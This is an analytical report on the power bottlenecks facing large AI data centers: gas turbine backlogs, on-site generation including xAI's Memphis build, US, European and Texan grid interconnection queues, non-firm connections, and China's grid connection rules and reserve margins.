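GE Vernova publishes enough figures to estimate its queue. Of its 116 gigawatts, 53 were firm orders and 63 were reservations. The company expected to reach an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026. If production stayed there, the backlog would take

116 ÷ 20 = 5.8 years

to clear. The company plans to make 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030, which shortens the queue. The schedule below assumes 27 gigawatts for 2029, halfway between the two targets.

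| Period | Turbines made | Backlog left |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 GW | 106 GW |
| 2027 | 20 GW | 86 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 62 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 35 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 5 GW |
| January–February 2031 | 5 GW | 0 |

A customer who joined the end of the line in July 2026 would therefore get a turbine after about 56 months. Before the boom, turbines shipped an average of 20 months after they were ordered, according to Pandey and colleagues. Some of that time was probably also spent in a queue, so the work itself takes at most 20 months. The queue therefore accounts for at least 36 of the 56 months, or nearly two thirds. Reservations cause much of that wait. If every holder dropped out, makers would clear the firm orders by the end of 2028.

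The company's own statements suggest a slightly longer wait. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was taking reservations for 2031 and had already sold more than half of that year's slots. In the schedule above, only a sixth of the 2031 output is sold. Most likely, some buyers chose later dates to suit their sites. If so, a customer who could take a turbine at short notice might find an earlier slot.

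GE Vernova is also signing contracts faster than its factories can fill them. In December its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected more than 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026 and at least 150 by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. If the backlog is 130 gigawatts at the end of 2026, the same production schedule would clear it in December 2031. After six months of production, the end of the queue would be ten months further away.

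Building the power plant can add to the wait for a turbine. Data-center owners who buy heavy-duty turbines usually want a combined-cycle plant, in which the turbine's hot exhaust boils water and the steam drives a second turbine, raising efficiency above 60%. Such a plant takes 24 to 30 months to build, install and test. If that work started only when the turbine arrived, a customer who ordered in July 2026 would get power between early and late 2033, about seven years after the order.

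Priority would remove the wait in the queue, but manufacturing would still take up to 20 months and construction 24 to 30 months. These stages can overlap, because crews can lay foundations and build the steam section while the factory makes the turbine. The gas turbine can also run alone before the steam section is ready. Even with perfect overlap, the full plant would take at least two years. To get one sooner, a government would have to take over a plant that someone else had nearly finished.

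### Smaller machines

Developers who can't wait buy smaller machines, often from whichever supplier can deliver soonest. The energy company Williams is building a plant for Meta in Ohio with 15 piston engines and 15 turbines of three different models. Pandey and colleagues take the mixture as a sign that Williams cared more about speed than easy maintenance.

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. It reaches full power within 5 to 10 minutes of a cold start, so it can serve as backup after the site joins the grid. Industrial turbines work in the same way but were designed for use on the ground. They run cooler, cost a little less and take about 20 minutes to start. Both kinds need hot-section parts from the same strained foundries, although the shortage is less severe than for heavy-duty turbines.

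Gas engines burn fuel in cylinders, as a car engine does. They run at much lower temperatures than gas turbines, so most of their parts are ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. High-speed engines produce 3 to 5 megawatts each and resemble the diesel generators that many data centers already keep for emergencies. Medium-speed engines produce up to 20 megawatts, but they are heavy and can take ten months to install.

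Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen ions pass through a hot ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from the gas, which drives a current. Fuel cells still emit carbon dioxide, but they produce little other air pollution because nothing burns, so permits are easier to obtain. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, sells them in units of 325 kilowatts. In 2025 it promised the software company Oracle that it could power an entire data center within 90 days. The cells themselves wear out after five or six years.

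| Type | Output per unit | Lead time | Installation | Cost per kW | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | $1,700–2,000 | 33–40% |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | weeks | $1,500–1,800 | 33–40% |
| Gas engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | weeks to 10 months | $1,700–2,000 | 40–50% |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | about 3 months (Bloom's claim) | weeks | $3,000–4,000 | 49–57% |

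Most of these figures come from Pandey and colleagues. The turbine efficiencies follow from their statement that a combined-cycle plant is 50–80% more efficient than a turbine alone, and the fuel-cell range follows from the heat rates they give. The range for engines reflects manufacturers' typical ratings.

Except for the fuel cells, new machines of these types still take a year or more to arrive, so they would not give a state power within months. Buyers who need power that soon have to find used or rented equipment. A refurbished industrial turbine can arrive in less than a year. Truck-mounted turbines of 16 to 30 megawatts and truck-mounted engines of a few megawatts can start within weeks if a rental company has any free, because renting avoids both the order queue and the manufacturing time.

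The supply of small machines is also limited. Solar Turbines, the Caterpillar subsidiary whose products several AI sites use, made an average of about 600 megawatts of turbines a year between 2020 and 2024. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which needs 320 megawatts, would take more than half of that annual output, and a cluster of a million would take more than five years' output. Caterpillar plans to raise turbine production two and a half times by 2030, and Bloom claimed it could reach 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026.

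A plant without a grid connection also needs spare machines. For a data center that draws 200 megawatts, Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30-megawatt turbines. Seven carry the load, an eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth allows for maintenance. At the same ratio, a 320-megawatt cluster would need about 14 turbines, 11 to run it and three spares. A cluster used only for training could do without the spares.

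When a small engine fails, the lost power is easier to replace, but using small engines means more maintenance. The same cluster would need at least 64 five-megawatt engines. If each had a minor service every 2,000 hours of operation, technicians would carry out about 280 a year.

All the gas-fired options need a pipeline with spare capacity. At 36% efficiency, a 320-megawatt plant burns about 2 million cubic meters of gas a day. In the US, gas-fired plants also need an air permit, which can take a year or more even in Texas. A government could waive the permit, but if the nearest large pipeline were far away, the plant would have to wait for a new pipeline.

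### Solar panels with batteries

Solar power avoids the turbine queue, the pipeline and the air permit. But the panels produce nothing at night, so they have to charge batteries during the day as well as run the cluster.

A 320-megawatt cluster uses 7,680 megawatt-hours a day. Solar panels in a sunny region might average 20% of their rated output over the year, so the site would need at least 1,600 megawatts of panels. Battery losses raise this to about 1,750 megawatts. Running the cluster on batteries for 16 hours would take about 5,100 megawatt-hours of storage. Grid companies usually buy two- to four-hour batteries, which would be far too small.

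At illustrative prices of $1,000 per kilowatt for the panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for the batteries, the plant would cost about $2.8 billion, or nearly $9,000 per kilowatt of steady supply. Aeroderivative turbines cost less than a quarter of that per kilowatt, before fuel and spare units. Prices in China are much lower. The panels would cover roughly 35 square kilometers. The cluster would still have to slow down or use another power source during a week of cloud or a dark winter month.

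Crews can install solar panels on many parts of a site at once, and the first rows can produce power before the last ones arrive. With enough workers and land, a large solar plant could probably be ready in about a year. Solar may be most useful to a state in a hurry as a supplement to a weak grid connection, since the site's batteries could charge from the grid when the lines have spare capacity.

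### xAI's cluster in Memphis

The best-known example of on-site generation is the first Colossus data center, which xAI built in an empty appliance factory in Memphis in 2024. The company says the job took 122 days, compared with the usual 18 months or more.

The factory's existing grid connection could supply only about 8 of the 150 megawatts the cluster needed, so the company rented generators. It got 16-megawatt gas turbines, which travel on ordinary long-haul trucks, from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, and 34 truck-mounted gas engines from VoltaGrid. Twenty similar engines make up a 50-megawatt VoltaGrid plant in San Antonio, so the 34 in Memphis could probably supply about 85 megawatts, more than half the cluster's peak demand.

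Tesla's Megapack batteries smoothed the sudden swings in the chips' power use and covered short failures. Because the cluster was for training, xAI did without diesel backup and needed fewer spare generators.

The turbines' air pollution soon caused a dispute. They stood near residential neighborhoods in southwest Memphis and emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. xAI at first ran them without air permits, and the county health department accepted the argument that temporary units needed none if they stayed less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, disagreed. In April 2025 it published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines, which it said could produce more than 400 megawatts. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organization, announced that it intended to sue. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July, when the grid was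 already supplying much of the site's power.

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 in Mississippi, which Pandey and colleagues interpret as a way to improve the odds of an early permit: Tennessee could not deliver one in time, and Mississippi allowed a plant of about a gigawatt. By the end of 2025 xAI had more than 500 megawatts of turbines near its data centers. It has also ordered 1.9 gigawatts of heavy-duty turbines from Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean newcomer to the market.

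The 122 days measure how fast a company can connect existing machines. xAI had a finished building, and someone else had already waited for the turbines to be delivered. A government could copy the method by taking over mobile generators within its borders, and it would be less likely than xAI to need a favorable permit. Twenty Solaris-type turbines would supply 320 megawatts, so the method could work for a first cluster of 100,000 chips. A cluster of a million chips would need 200 turbines, and few countries have close to that many to rent or seize.

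### Whether the boom will last

On-site plants cost more to run than a grid connection, but opening early is worth a lot to an AI company. Pandey and colleagues estimate that AI computing brings in $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so a 200-megawatt site that opens six months early would bring in an extra $1.0–1.2 billion. The nine aeroderivative turbines for such a site would cost at most $540 million. Even after paying for chips and staff, the company has a strong reason to pay for speed. Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said speed is "currently more critical than efficiency" for its customers.

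The case depends on how long AI companies keep spending. In November 2026 the Japanese investment company SoftBank recorded a $3.7 billion charge after revising its equipment purchases for several data-center projects. For one of them, in Ohio, it had ordered just under 8 gigawatts of equipment from the turbine maker GE Vernova. GE Vernova's shares fell because investors took this as a sign that demand had peaked, according to HeadTopics' *GE VERNOVA*. Strazik replied that SoftBank had already paid more than half the contract's value and that 150 gigawatts under contract would nearly sell out production through 2032.

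His reply supports the near-term order book better than the 2032 date. A customer that has paid half the price of its turbines will probably take them or try to resell them. But GE Vernova expects 60 of its 150 gigawatts to be reservations, which cost much less to abandon.

Data-center operators are about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas-equipment customers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, though their share of the capacity may differ. Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, including 70 to 80 for purposes other than data centers, such as replacing coal plants. On those figures, the market without data centers would be about a third smaller but still more than twice the 30 gigawatts a year that Cavada gives for the decade before the pandemic.

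If an AI treaty stopped companies from building large clusters, they would cancel some of their gas turbine orders and reservations, and used turbines might come up for sale. A state that left the treaty several years later could face a shorter wait than buyers do now. The wait probably wouldn't disappear, because most of the demand for turbines has nothing to do with AI.

### China's turbines and why it hardly needs them

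China has the third-highest demand for gas turbines, after the US and the Middle East, according to S&P Global's interview with Cavada. Its three big makers of power-station equipment have long depended on foreign designs for heavy-duty turbines. Dongfang Electric worked with Mitsubishi, Harbin Electric with GE, and Shanghai Electric with Siemens and later the Italian company Ansaldo Energia. The foreign partners usually kept control of the technology for the hottest parts.

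China's own turbine designs are newer than foreign ones and mostly smaller. Dongfang's G50, which produces 50 megawatts, entered commercial service in 2023. Engineers first fired a 300-megawatt Chinese design in 2024, but the best Western and Japanese models produce much more and have been running for years. If other countries imposed an embargo after China left an AI treaty, Chinese factories could probably keep making the G50, but they might lack blades and other parts for the foreign-designed models.

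Seven G50s could power a first cluster of 100,000 GB300-class chips without any imported turbines. China also makes large gas and diesel engines, and it produces most of the world's solar panels and batteries. But it imports roughly two fifths of its natural gas, so a gas-fired cluster would increase demand for a fuel that an embargo could make scarce.

Coal plants avoid both problems. They use steam turbines, and the steam in even the most modern plants is only about 600 °C, which blades can withstand without internal cooling or single-crystal casting. Chinese factories make these turbines in large numbers with domestic parts. More importantly, China already has a very large fleet of coal plants connected to its grid. A cluster that draws on that fleet needs a transmission line and a substation, but no gas turbine.

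## Grid connections: the studies, the queue and the construction

Before a cluster can draw on existing power stations, the grid company has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and it often has to build new ones. In the US and Europe, this can take longer than getting a transformer.

Grid connections have two queues, which people often confuse. Power plants and large batteries wait in one for permission to sell electricity, and data centers and other large loads wait in the other for permission to use it. The best-known US figure, a wait of about five years, applies to power plants. A data center that buys all its electricity joins only the queue for loads. If it has its own power plant and wants to sell the surplus, it must join both.

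The generator queue can also delay data centers, since a region short of electricity may be unable to serve them until new plants connect. A state with idle power plants avoids this problem because those plants are already connected.

### From application to live power

Generators and loads go through similar steps. The durations below are rough estimates for a large load in the US, except the figure for long lines, which comes from McKinsey's *Powering AI*.

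| Step | What happens | Kind of time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer shows it controls the land, pays a deposit and describes the load | Paperwork | Weeks |
| Wait for a study | Engineers work through earlier requests | Waiting | Months to years |
| Studies | Engineers model load flow, faults and stability | Engineering work | 3–12 months |
| Costs and agreement | The parties settle who pays for upgrades and sign a contract | Paperwork | 1–6 months |
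| Construction | Crews build or strengthen lines and substations | Building | 1–3 years, but often over 10 for a long new line |
| Energization | Crews test the equipment and switch it on | Building | Weeks |

The load-flow study calculates how much power each line and transformer would carry at the busiest hours. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 400 megawatts, supply a town that uses 300. A 320-megawatt cluster would raise the total to 620, which the two lines could easily carry together. But grid companies plan for the loss of any single line, and the remaining one could carry only 400. The study would therefore show that a third line is needed, even though an overload would occur only if one of the existing lines failed at a busy time.

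The fault study checks what happens in a short circuit. New lines and transformers give current more paths to the fault, so an existing circuit breaker may no longer be able to interrupt the current. If so, the utility has to replace the breaker.

The stability study tests whether the grid would return to normal after a disturbance. Data centers make that recovery harder because their protective electronics can all react to the same dip in voltage. On July 22, 2026, a routine fault caused data centers drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts to switch to their own generators at once, the largest such event PJM (2026) has recorded. The operators kept the grid running, but a government that skipped this study for a very large cluster would risk a blackout spreading well beyond the site.

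*Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compares the requirements of seven US utilities and grid operators and finds no common definition of a large load. The Virginia utility Dominion uses a threshold of 50 megawatts, while ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, uses 75. Several utilities set no threshold and judge each case separately. Nearly all of the seven insist on approving the customer's protective equipment before switching on the power, so a finished substation can go unused if its relays fail inspection.

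Putting a project first in line would remove the wait for a study, and a determined government could cut the paperwork to days. Engineers would still have to do the studies, but for a single cluster at a known site they could probably finish the essential calculations in a few weeks, so construction would take up most of the remaining time.

### Power plants in the US queue

At the end of 2025, developers were seeking connections for 2,061 gigawatts of power plants and storage, while installed US generating capacity was about 1,280 gigawatts. The queue was 10% smaller than a year earlier and well below its 2023 peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts. The American Public Power Association takes these queue figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual survey, the standard source.

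*The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026), which uses the same survey, reports that plants that began operating in 2024 and 2025 did so a median of 5.2 years after requesting a connection. The median was less than two years for plants that opened between 2000 and 2007. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026.

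These medians cover only projects that reached operation, and most projects never do. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and about 75% had withdrawn. Of the projects that sign a connection agreement, more than 40% still drop out.

In 2025, the median time to reach the agreement was well over three years, much of it spent waiting or repeating work. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, told grid operators to study requests in batches instead of one at a time. Its rules allow 45 days for applications, 60 for consulting the applicants and 150 for the study, a total of 255 days, which is less than a quarter of three years. Engineers must then design the physical connection, but this would hardly take the rest of the time.

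Withdrawals cause much of the repeated work. If ten projects share a $100 million upgrade, each pays $10 million. If two withdraw, the others owe $12.5 million each, and another may decide that its project is no longer profitable. Engineers also have to redo calculations that assumed the withdrawn plants would be built. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, published in Works in Progress, describes an extreme case in which a new study raised a wind farm's share of the costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened.

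Heidari argues that withdrawals can spread through the queue like defaults through a banking system. In all seven regions she studied, withdrawals came in bursts, the largest of which was 67 times its region's monthly average. But shared deadlines could produce the same pattern, because developers often have to pay a large deposit or leave by a certain date. Her simulation shows that a chain reaction is possible in principle. When each project was linked to 20 others, the withdrawal of 10% eventually led almost all of them to withdraw. This did not happen when the remaining projects shared the costs in proportion, so the risk depends heavily on the rules for dividing costs.

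A government that decided for itself which projects to connect would avoid most of this. It could assume in its studies that every project on the list would go ahead, and pay for the upgrades itself.

### How long data centers wait

Waits for data centers vary more by place, because each utility runs its own process. In PJM's region, which covers 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, the studies alone take about two years. In 2024 Dominion warned developers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, that big new sites could wait up to seven years for power. Song and colleagues give a typical range of 5 to 10 years for the grid work. That is plausible for crowded areas, but a site beside a strong substation with spare capacity could connect much sooner.

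The longest reported waits are in Europe. In 2025 the energy think tank Ember put the average at seven to ten years in the main hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, with some projects facing 13 years. Ireland's grid operator told developers in 2022 not to expect new connections around Dublin before 2028. Companies want these locations because they are close to customers and other data centers. That proximity matters much less for training, so a government choosing a site for a training cluster could look first for spare grid capacity outside these hubs.

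### Requests for sites that nobody will build

A developer can ask several utilities to connect the same project and build wherever it gets power first. Other developers apply before they have a customer, hoping to sell the site with its place in the queue. Each application can make sense for the developer, but together they overwhelm the engineers who have to study them.

McKinsey estimates that US requests from large loads add up to nine times the growth in data-center demand it expects by 2030, which is about 120 gigawatts. Even projects with contracts or a high chance of starting within a year add up to twice that growth. These ratios depend on McKinsey's demand forecast, but there is independent evidence from Ohio, where requests fell from 30 gigawatts to 5.64 after the utility AEP Ohio introduced a special tariff for large loads.

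That 81% drop shows that stricter terms can shorten a list quickly, although some of the projects that left may have been real but had weaker finances. The remaining 5.64 gigawatts still need lines and substations, so inflated requests mostly add to the time spent in the queue. They also make it hard for utilities to know which upgrades to start building.

Higher deposits are the usual remedy. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, arguing that developers know better than officials whether their projects will succeed. A state-directed economy could choose which projects to connect first. It would sometimes choose badly, but that hardly matters for one cluster with a known purpose.

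### The federal reforms of 2025 and 2026

On October 23, 2025, the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. FERC then reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centers next to power plants, including connections with limited rights to draw from the grid.

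On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to show that their existing rules were fair or propose better ones, rather than writing a single national rule. Mondaq's *FERC Directs Midcontinent Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff* (2026) lists FERC's complaints about one of them, MISO, which runs much of the grid in the central US. MISO's rules lacked a clear process for studying large loads, protection for other customers against paying for those loads' upgrades, and terms for loads beside power plants. They also offered no suitable service for flexible loads and no special provision for studying a new plant together with the load it would serve.

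All six operators have since proposed new rules. PJM wants to study power plants and large loads together in 12 months instead of two years, according to PJM (2026). It would first screen out weak projects, then do one full study instead of three. But a data-center trade group told PJM's board that combining the studies could lengthen delays, as The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports.

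Even if the plan works, it will take time to help anyone. PJM has asked FERC to rule by mid-March 2027, almost 17 months after the energy secretary's request. PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first 12-month cycle would then end in late 2028, and construction would follow.

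Divided authority is one reason for the slow pace. FERC oversees transmission, while the states decide where data centers may be built and how utilities serve them. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

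### The pause in Texas

Texas had a reputation for fast connections, and most of its grid is outside FERC's control. Walton (2026) reports in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that ERCOT faced an estimated 474 gigawatts of requests by August 2026. That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served. ERCOT had planned to study large loads together in a first round called Batch Zero.

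On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott stopped the round and ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. In September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data center permits until the audit was complete. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that he wanted data centers to pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need, so that households would not have to.

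The environmental regulator resumed its reviews of air pollution and stormwater permits, which don't cover grid connections, in November, after ERCOT had finished gathering information. ERCOT planned to present its full findings on December 10 and discuss them with the state's utility regulator a week later, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott had lost his reelection bid to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules. She takes office in January, so developers could face a second halt soon after the first.

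The episode suggests that strong political control does not always make connections faster. Abbott could stop hundreds of projects with a letter, but he could not have built the substations needed for 474 gigawatts that way. Local opposition also directly affected policy through an election, which would be much less of a risk for a government like China's.

### Connecting before the upgrades are finished

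A non-firm connection lets a customer start early if it agrees to use less power when the grid is short of capacity. In the example with two lines, the 320-megawatt cluster could connect without a third line. If one line failed while the town was using its full 300 megawatts, the cluster would have to cut its demand to 100 megawatts within minutes. At all other times, it could run normally.

Several US operators are now writing such terms. PJM proposes an interim service until the upgrades are ready, and permanent services for customers willing to accept limits. A customer would have to show that it can cut demand within five minutes. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one failure and end it after a second, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid in much of the Great Plains, offers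 a conditional connection for up to seven years.

A data center with its own power plant can also reserve grid capacity for only part of its demand. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt load beside a 900-megawatt plant. The site could buy 100 megawatts of firm service, and PJM would plan the grid for only that amount. The site would need automatic controls to stop it from drawing more if the plant failed.

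ERCOT already uses a similar "connect and manage" approach for power plants. A new plant can start selling power before all the grid upgrades are complete, but must reduce its output when lines are full. According to Works in Progress, this is a large part of why plants connect faster in Texas than elsewhere. Other US regions also offer non-firm service, but developers choose the slower, firm kind for 87% of the capacity they request, mostly because non-firm plants can't earn payments for being available at peak times.

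The best-known estimate of how much room flexibility could create comes from Duke University. Its researchers calculated that the existing US grid could take 98 gigawatts of new load if the new customers gave up an average of 0.5% of their annual consumption, according to Mishra, Omidi and Almassalkhi (2026), in *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections*. That is about four fifths of the growth McKinsey expects from data centers by 2030. For a customer that would otherwise run at full power all year, half a percent amounts to

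0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 hours

of lost operation. In practice the cuts would usually be partial and spread over more hours. The Duke estimate compares demand with the generating capacity of whole regions. It doesn't check whether the lines to a particular site have room, so a cluster at a badly connected site could still have to wait or accept much deeper cuts.

Fatima and Li (2026), in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity*, modeled that local problem on a small distribution network. A data center at one constrained point could have about 10.5 megawatts of computing equipment under normal operation. Shifting its work to quieter hours and using its batteries raised this limit by only 2–5%. Rerouting power by opening and closing switches elsewhere in the network raised it by more than 40%. With both methods, the limit rose to between 15.3 and 16 megawatts. The result comes from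 one low-voltage test network and doesn't translate directly to a cluster 20 times larger, but it suggests that a grid company looking for spare capacity should examine its own switching options before relying on the customer to adjust its demand.

How far a data center can cut its power demand depends on the work it does. Mishra and colleagues simulated a year at a site with a peak demand of 100 megawatts, where interactive services that could not slow down used most of the power. Flexible work averaged only 14 megawatts, of which the site could cut 7 for half an hour or 5 for four hours. Adding a 5-megawatt generator and a small battery reduced the work the site had to postpone by about 90%.

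A cluster used only for training would be far more flexible. In the same model, halving the power to a job reduces its speed by 19% to 43%, depending on how much of its time it spends computing instead of waiting for data. The 320-megawatt cluster in the example would have to cut its demand by more than two thirds, so its operator would also need to pause some jobs or draw on batteries. Starting a year or two earlier would easily make up for losing a few days of training a year. A government in a hurry would therefore almost certainly use a non-firm connection, whatever its normal rules were.

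### Connecting a data center in China

David Fishman, a consultant who studies the Chinese power sector, has called grid connection "a non-issue in China". The industry's structure supports his view. In most provinces a single state-owned company plans, builds and operates the grid, so there is no separate utility or transmission owner to negotiate with. State Grid and China Southern Power Grid serve most of the country. The government-owned Inner Mongolia Power runs the grid around Horinger and Ulanqab, where the two large campuses described earlier are.

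A large data center needs approval from the provincial planning authority, which reviews its energy use. The developer also applies to the grid company, which studies the connection and proposes a supply plan. Provincial or local governments approve the new lines and substations, usually at 110 or 220 kilovolts. A provincial government that wants the data center therefore strongly influences nearly every permission the project needs. Some national rules could still be an obstacle, such as the requirement that new data centers in the main hubs get most of their electricity from renewable sources, but the central government could waive them.

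China also limits how long a grid company may spend on its part of the process. A 2020 notice from the national planning and energy authorities set the limit at 22 working days for a high-voltage customer with one supply line and 32 for a customer with two. A large data center would normally want two, so its limit would be about six and a half weeks. This covers the supply plan, the design review, the inspections and the final connection. It excludes the time the customer takes to design and build its substation and the time the grid company takes to strengthen its own network, so the full wait for power can be longer.

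Construction takes much longer than the paperwork. A typical Chinese 110-kilovolt substation with three 63-MVA transformers can supply about 180 megawatts, which is too little for 100,000 current chips. A cluster of that size would need two such substations or one at 220 kilovolts. Construction time depends mainly on what has already been built. The estimates below are rough and assume ordinary Chinese practice and no queue for equipment.

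| Starting point | What crews must build | Time to power |
|---|---|---|
| Substation with spare capacity next to the site | Cables and switchgear | 2–4 months |
| Substation with room for more transformers | Transformers and switchgear | 4–9 months |
| Strong 220 kV line nearby | A new substation and a short line | 12–18 months |
| No strong line nearby | A long high-voltage line as well | 2 years or more |

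China has prepared some places for data centers in advance. In 2022 the government chose ten areas for large groups of data centers under a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". One area covers Horinger and part of Ulanqab, and others include Zhongwei in the northwestern region of Ningxia and Gui'an in the southwestern province of Guizhou. Because planners know where the demand will appear, the grid company can start on a substation before any customer applies. A data center there may therefore connect quickly because the work began years earlier.

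The next building planned at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia should need about 190 megawatts, including cooling and losses, which a single 240 MVA transformer could carry. If the existing substation has room for another transformer, the expansion needs no new substation, and the second row of the table applies.

Ulanqab is a harder test. The growth that Epoch AI projects for the VNET campus there by the third quarter of 2027 comes to about 670 megawatts with cooling and losses, which would need nearly the full capacity of three 240 MVA transformers. Meeting that date would show that a Chinese grid company can deliver enough power for two clusters of 100,000 current chips at one campus on a commercial schedule. We still wouldn't know how long the connection took, because crews may have started on the lines and substations long before the expansion became public.

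Fishman's claim is convincing about the queue. Chinese developers face nothing like the American queue of thousands of speculative requests, and a project with government backing can get through the approvals in weeks or months. But "non-issue" is too strong a description of the total wait. A new 220-kilovolt substation probably takes at least a year, and longer at a remote site. That hardly matters to a company whose building takes just as long, which could explain why developers in China seldom complain about it. It would delay a state that already had chips and an empty building, unless the state had chosen a site with a substation ready.

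## Spare generating capacity: what counts and how much China has

A new substation is useful only if power stations on the same grid can produce more than other users need. By the Chinese government's measure, the surplus China could count on at the busiest hour in the summer of 2025 was less than 10%. Its total generating capacity makes the surplus appear much larger, because in the summer of 2026 that capacity was more than two and a half times peak demand.

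### Four meanings of "spare"

The reserve margin is generating capacity above peak demand, as a percentage of peak demand:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

The result depends on which measure of capacity the formula uses. Installed, or nameplate, capacity is what all the plants could produce together under ideal conditions. Firm capacity is the part operators can count on when power is most needed, after allowing for darkness, calm weather, low rivers and breakdowns.

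People also call a plant spare if it runs fewer hours than it could, and they call electricity spare if wind and solar farms could produce it but operators make them cut their output because the grid can't use it. This practice is known as curtailment.

An imaginary island has ten 10-megawatt coal units and 100 megawatts of solar panels. Demand averages 50 megawatts and peaks at 80 in the evening, after sunset. Installed capacity is 200 megawatts, so the reserve margin looks like 150%. But the panels produce nothing in the evening and one coal unit is usually under repair, so firm capacity is 90 megawatts and the firm margin is 12.5%. Over the year, the coal units run at about a third of their capacity on average. At noon the island uses 60 megawatts. The panels could supply 75, but the coal units must keep producing 10 to be ready for the evening, so the island uses only 50 megawatts of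 solar power and wastes the other 25.

If a 20-megawatt data center opens on the island, it can use most of the power wasted at noon. But in the evening, demand rises to 100 megawatts, which is 10 more than the island can supply. This shortfall can be predicted only from the firm margin.

### China's margin, with and without the weather

China had 4,160 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of October 2026, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). The record for peak demand is 1,557 gigawatts, as reported in ITHome's *国家发改委：预计今年供暖季全国最高用电负荷将达 15.2 亿千瓦左右*, and dates from August 7. The nominal reserve margin is therefore

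(4,160 − 1,557) ÷ 1,557 ≈ 167%

About 120 gigawatts of that capacity opened after June, so the June total of 4,040 gigawatts is a better basis for calculating last summer's firm margin. Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026) gives the solar, wind and nuclear capacity. Tang's *China's total installed power capacity expected to exceed 50 bln kW* (2026) gives hydropower's share of the total as 11.2%. The remaining 1,572 gigawatts are thermal plants, which burn mostly coal.

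The table estimates how much each source could supply at the record peak.

| Source | Installed | Late afternoon | After sunset | After sunset, bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 1,572 GW | 1,336 GW (85%) | 1,336 GW (85%) | 1,258 GW (80%) |
| Nuclear | 66 GW | 63 GW (95%) | 63 GW (95%) | 63 GW (95%) |
| Hydropower | 452 GW | 316 GW (70%) | 316 GW (70%) | 271 GW (60%) |
| Wind | 680 GW | 68 GW (10%) | 68 GW (10%) | 34 GW (5%) |
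| Solar | 1,270 GW | 254 GW (20%) | 0 | 0 |
| Grid batteries | not counted | 0 | 60 GW | 60 GW |
| Total | 4,040 GW | 2,037 GW | 1,843 GW | 1,686 GW |
| Surplus over 1,557 GW | 2,483 GW | 480 GW | 286 GW | 129 GW |
| Margin | 159% | 31% | 18% | 8% |

The percentages are rough assumptions, not Chinese data. The 20% for solar is the lower end of what South Korean officials expect at their summer peak, according to OhmyNews' *올여름 최대 전력수요 98.8GW... 8월 3주께 최대 전망* (2026). The battery figure follows from the Chinese government's power-system plan for 2026–30, which calls for adding 80 gigawatts of grid batteries able to support the peak, for a total of 140. The last two columns assume demand is still at its record after sunset, which is probably too pessimistic.

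The same plan gives an official figure for the firm margin, a "supply adequacy ratio" of less than 1.1 for 2025, and sets a binding target of more than 1.1 for 2030. A National Energy Administration official explained that a ratio of 1.1 leaves 10% of supply capability spare at peak demand, according to ITHome's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*. Demand peaked at 1,508 gigawatts in 2025, so the surplus was less than about 150 gigawatts. The plan doesn't include the formula for the ratio, but this surplus is closest to the table's last column, which suggests that officials plan for a bad evening.

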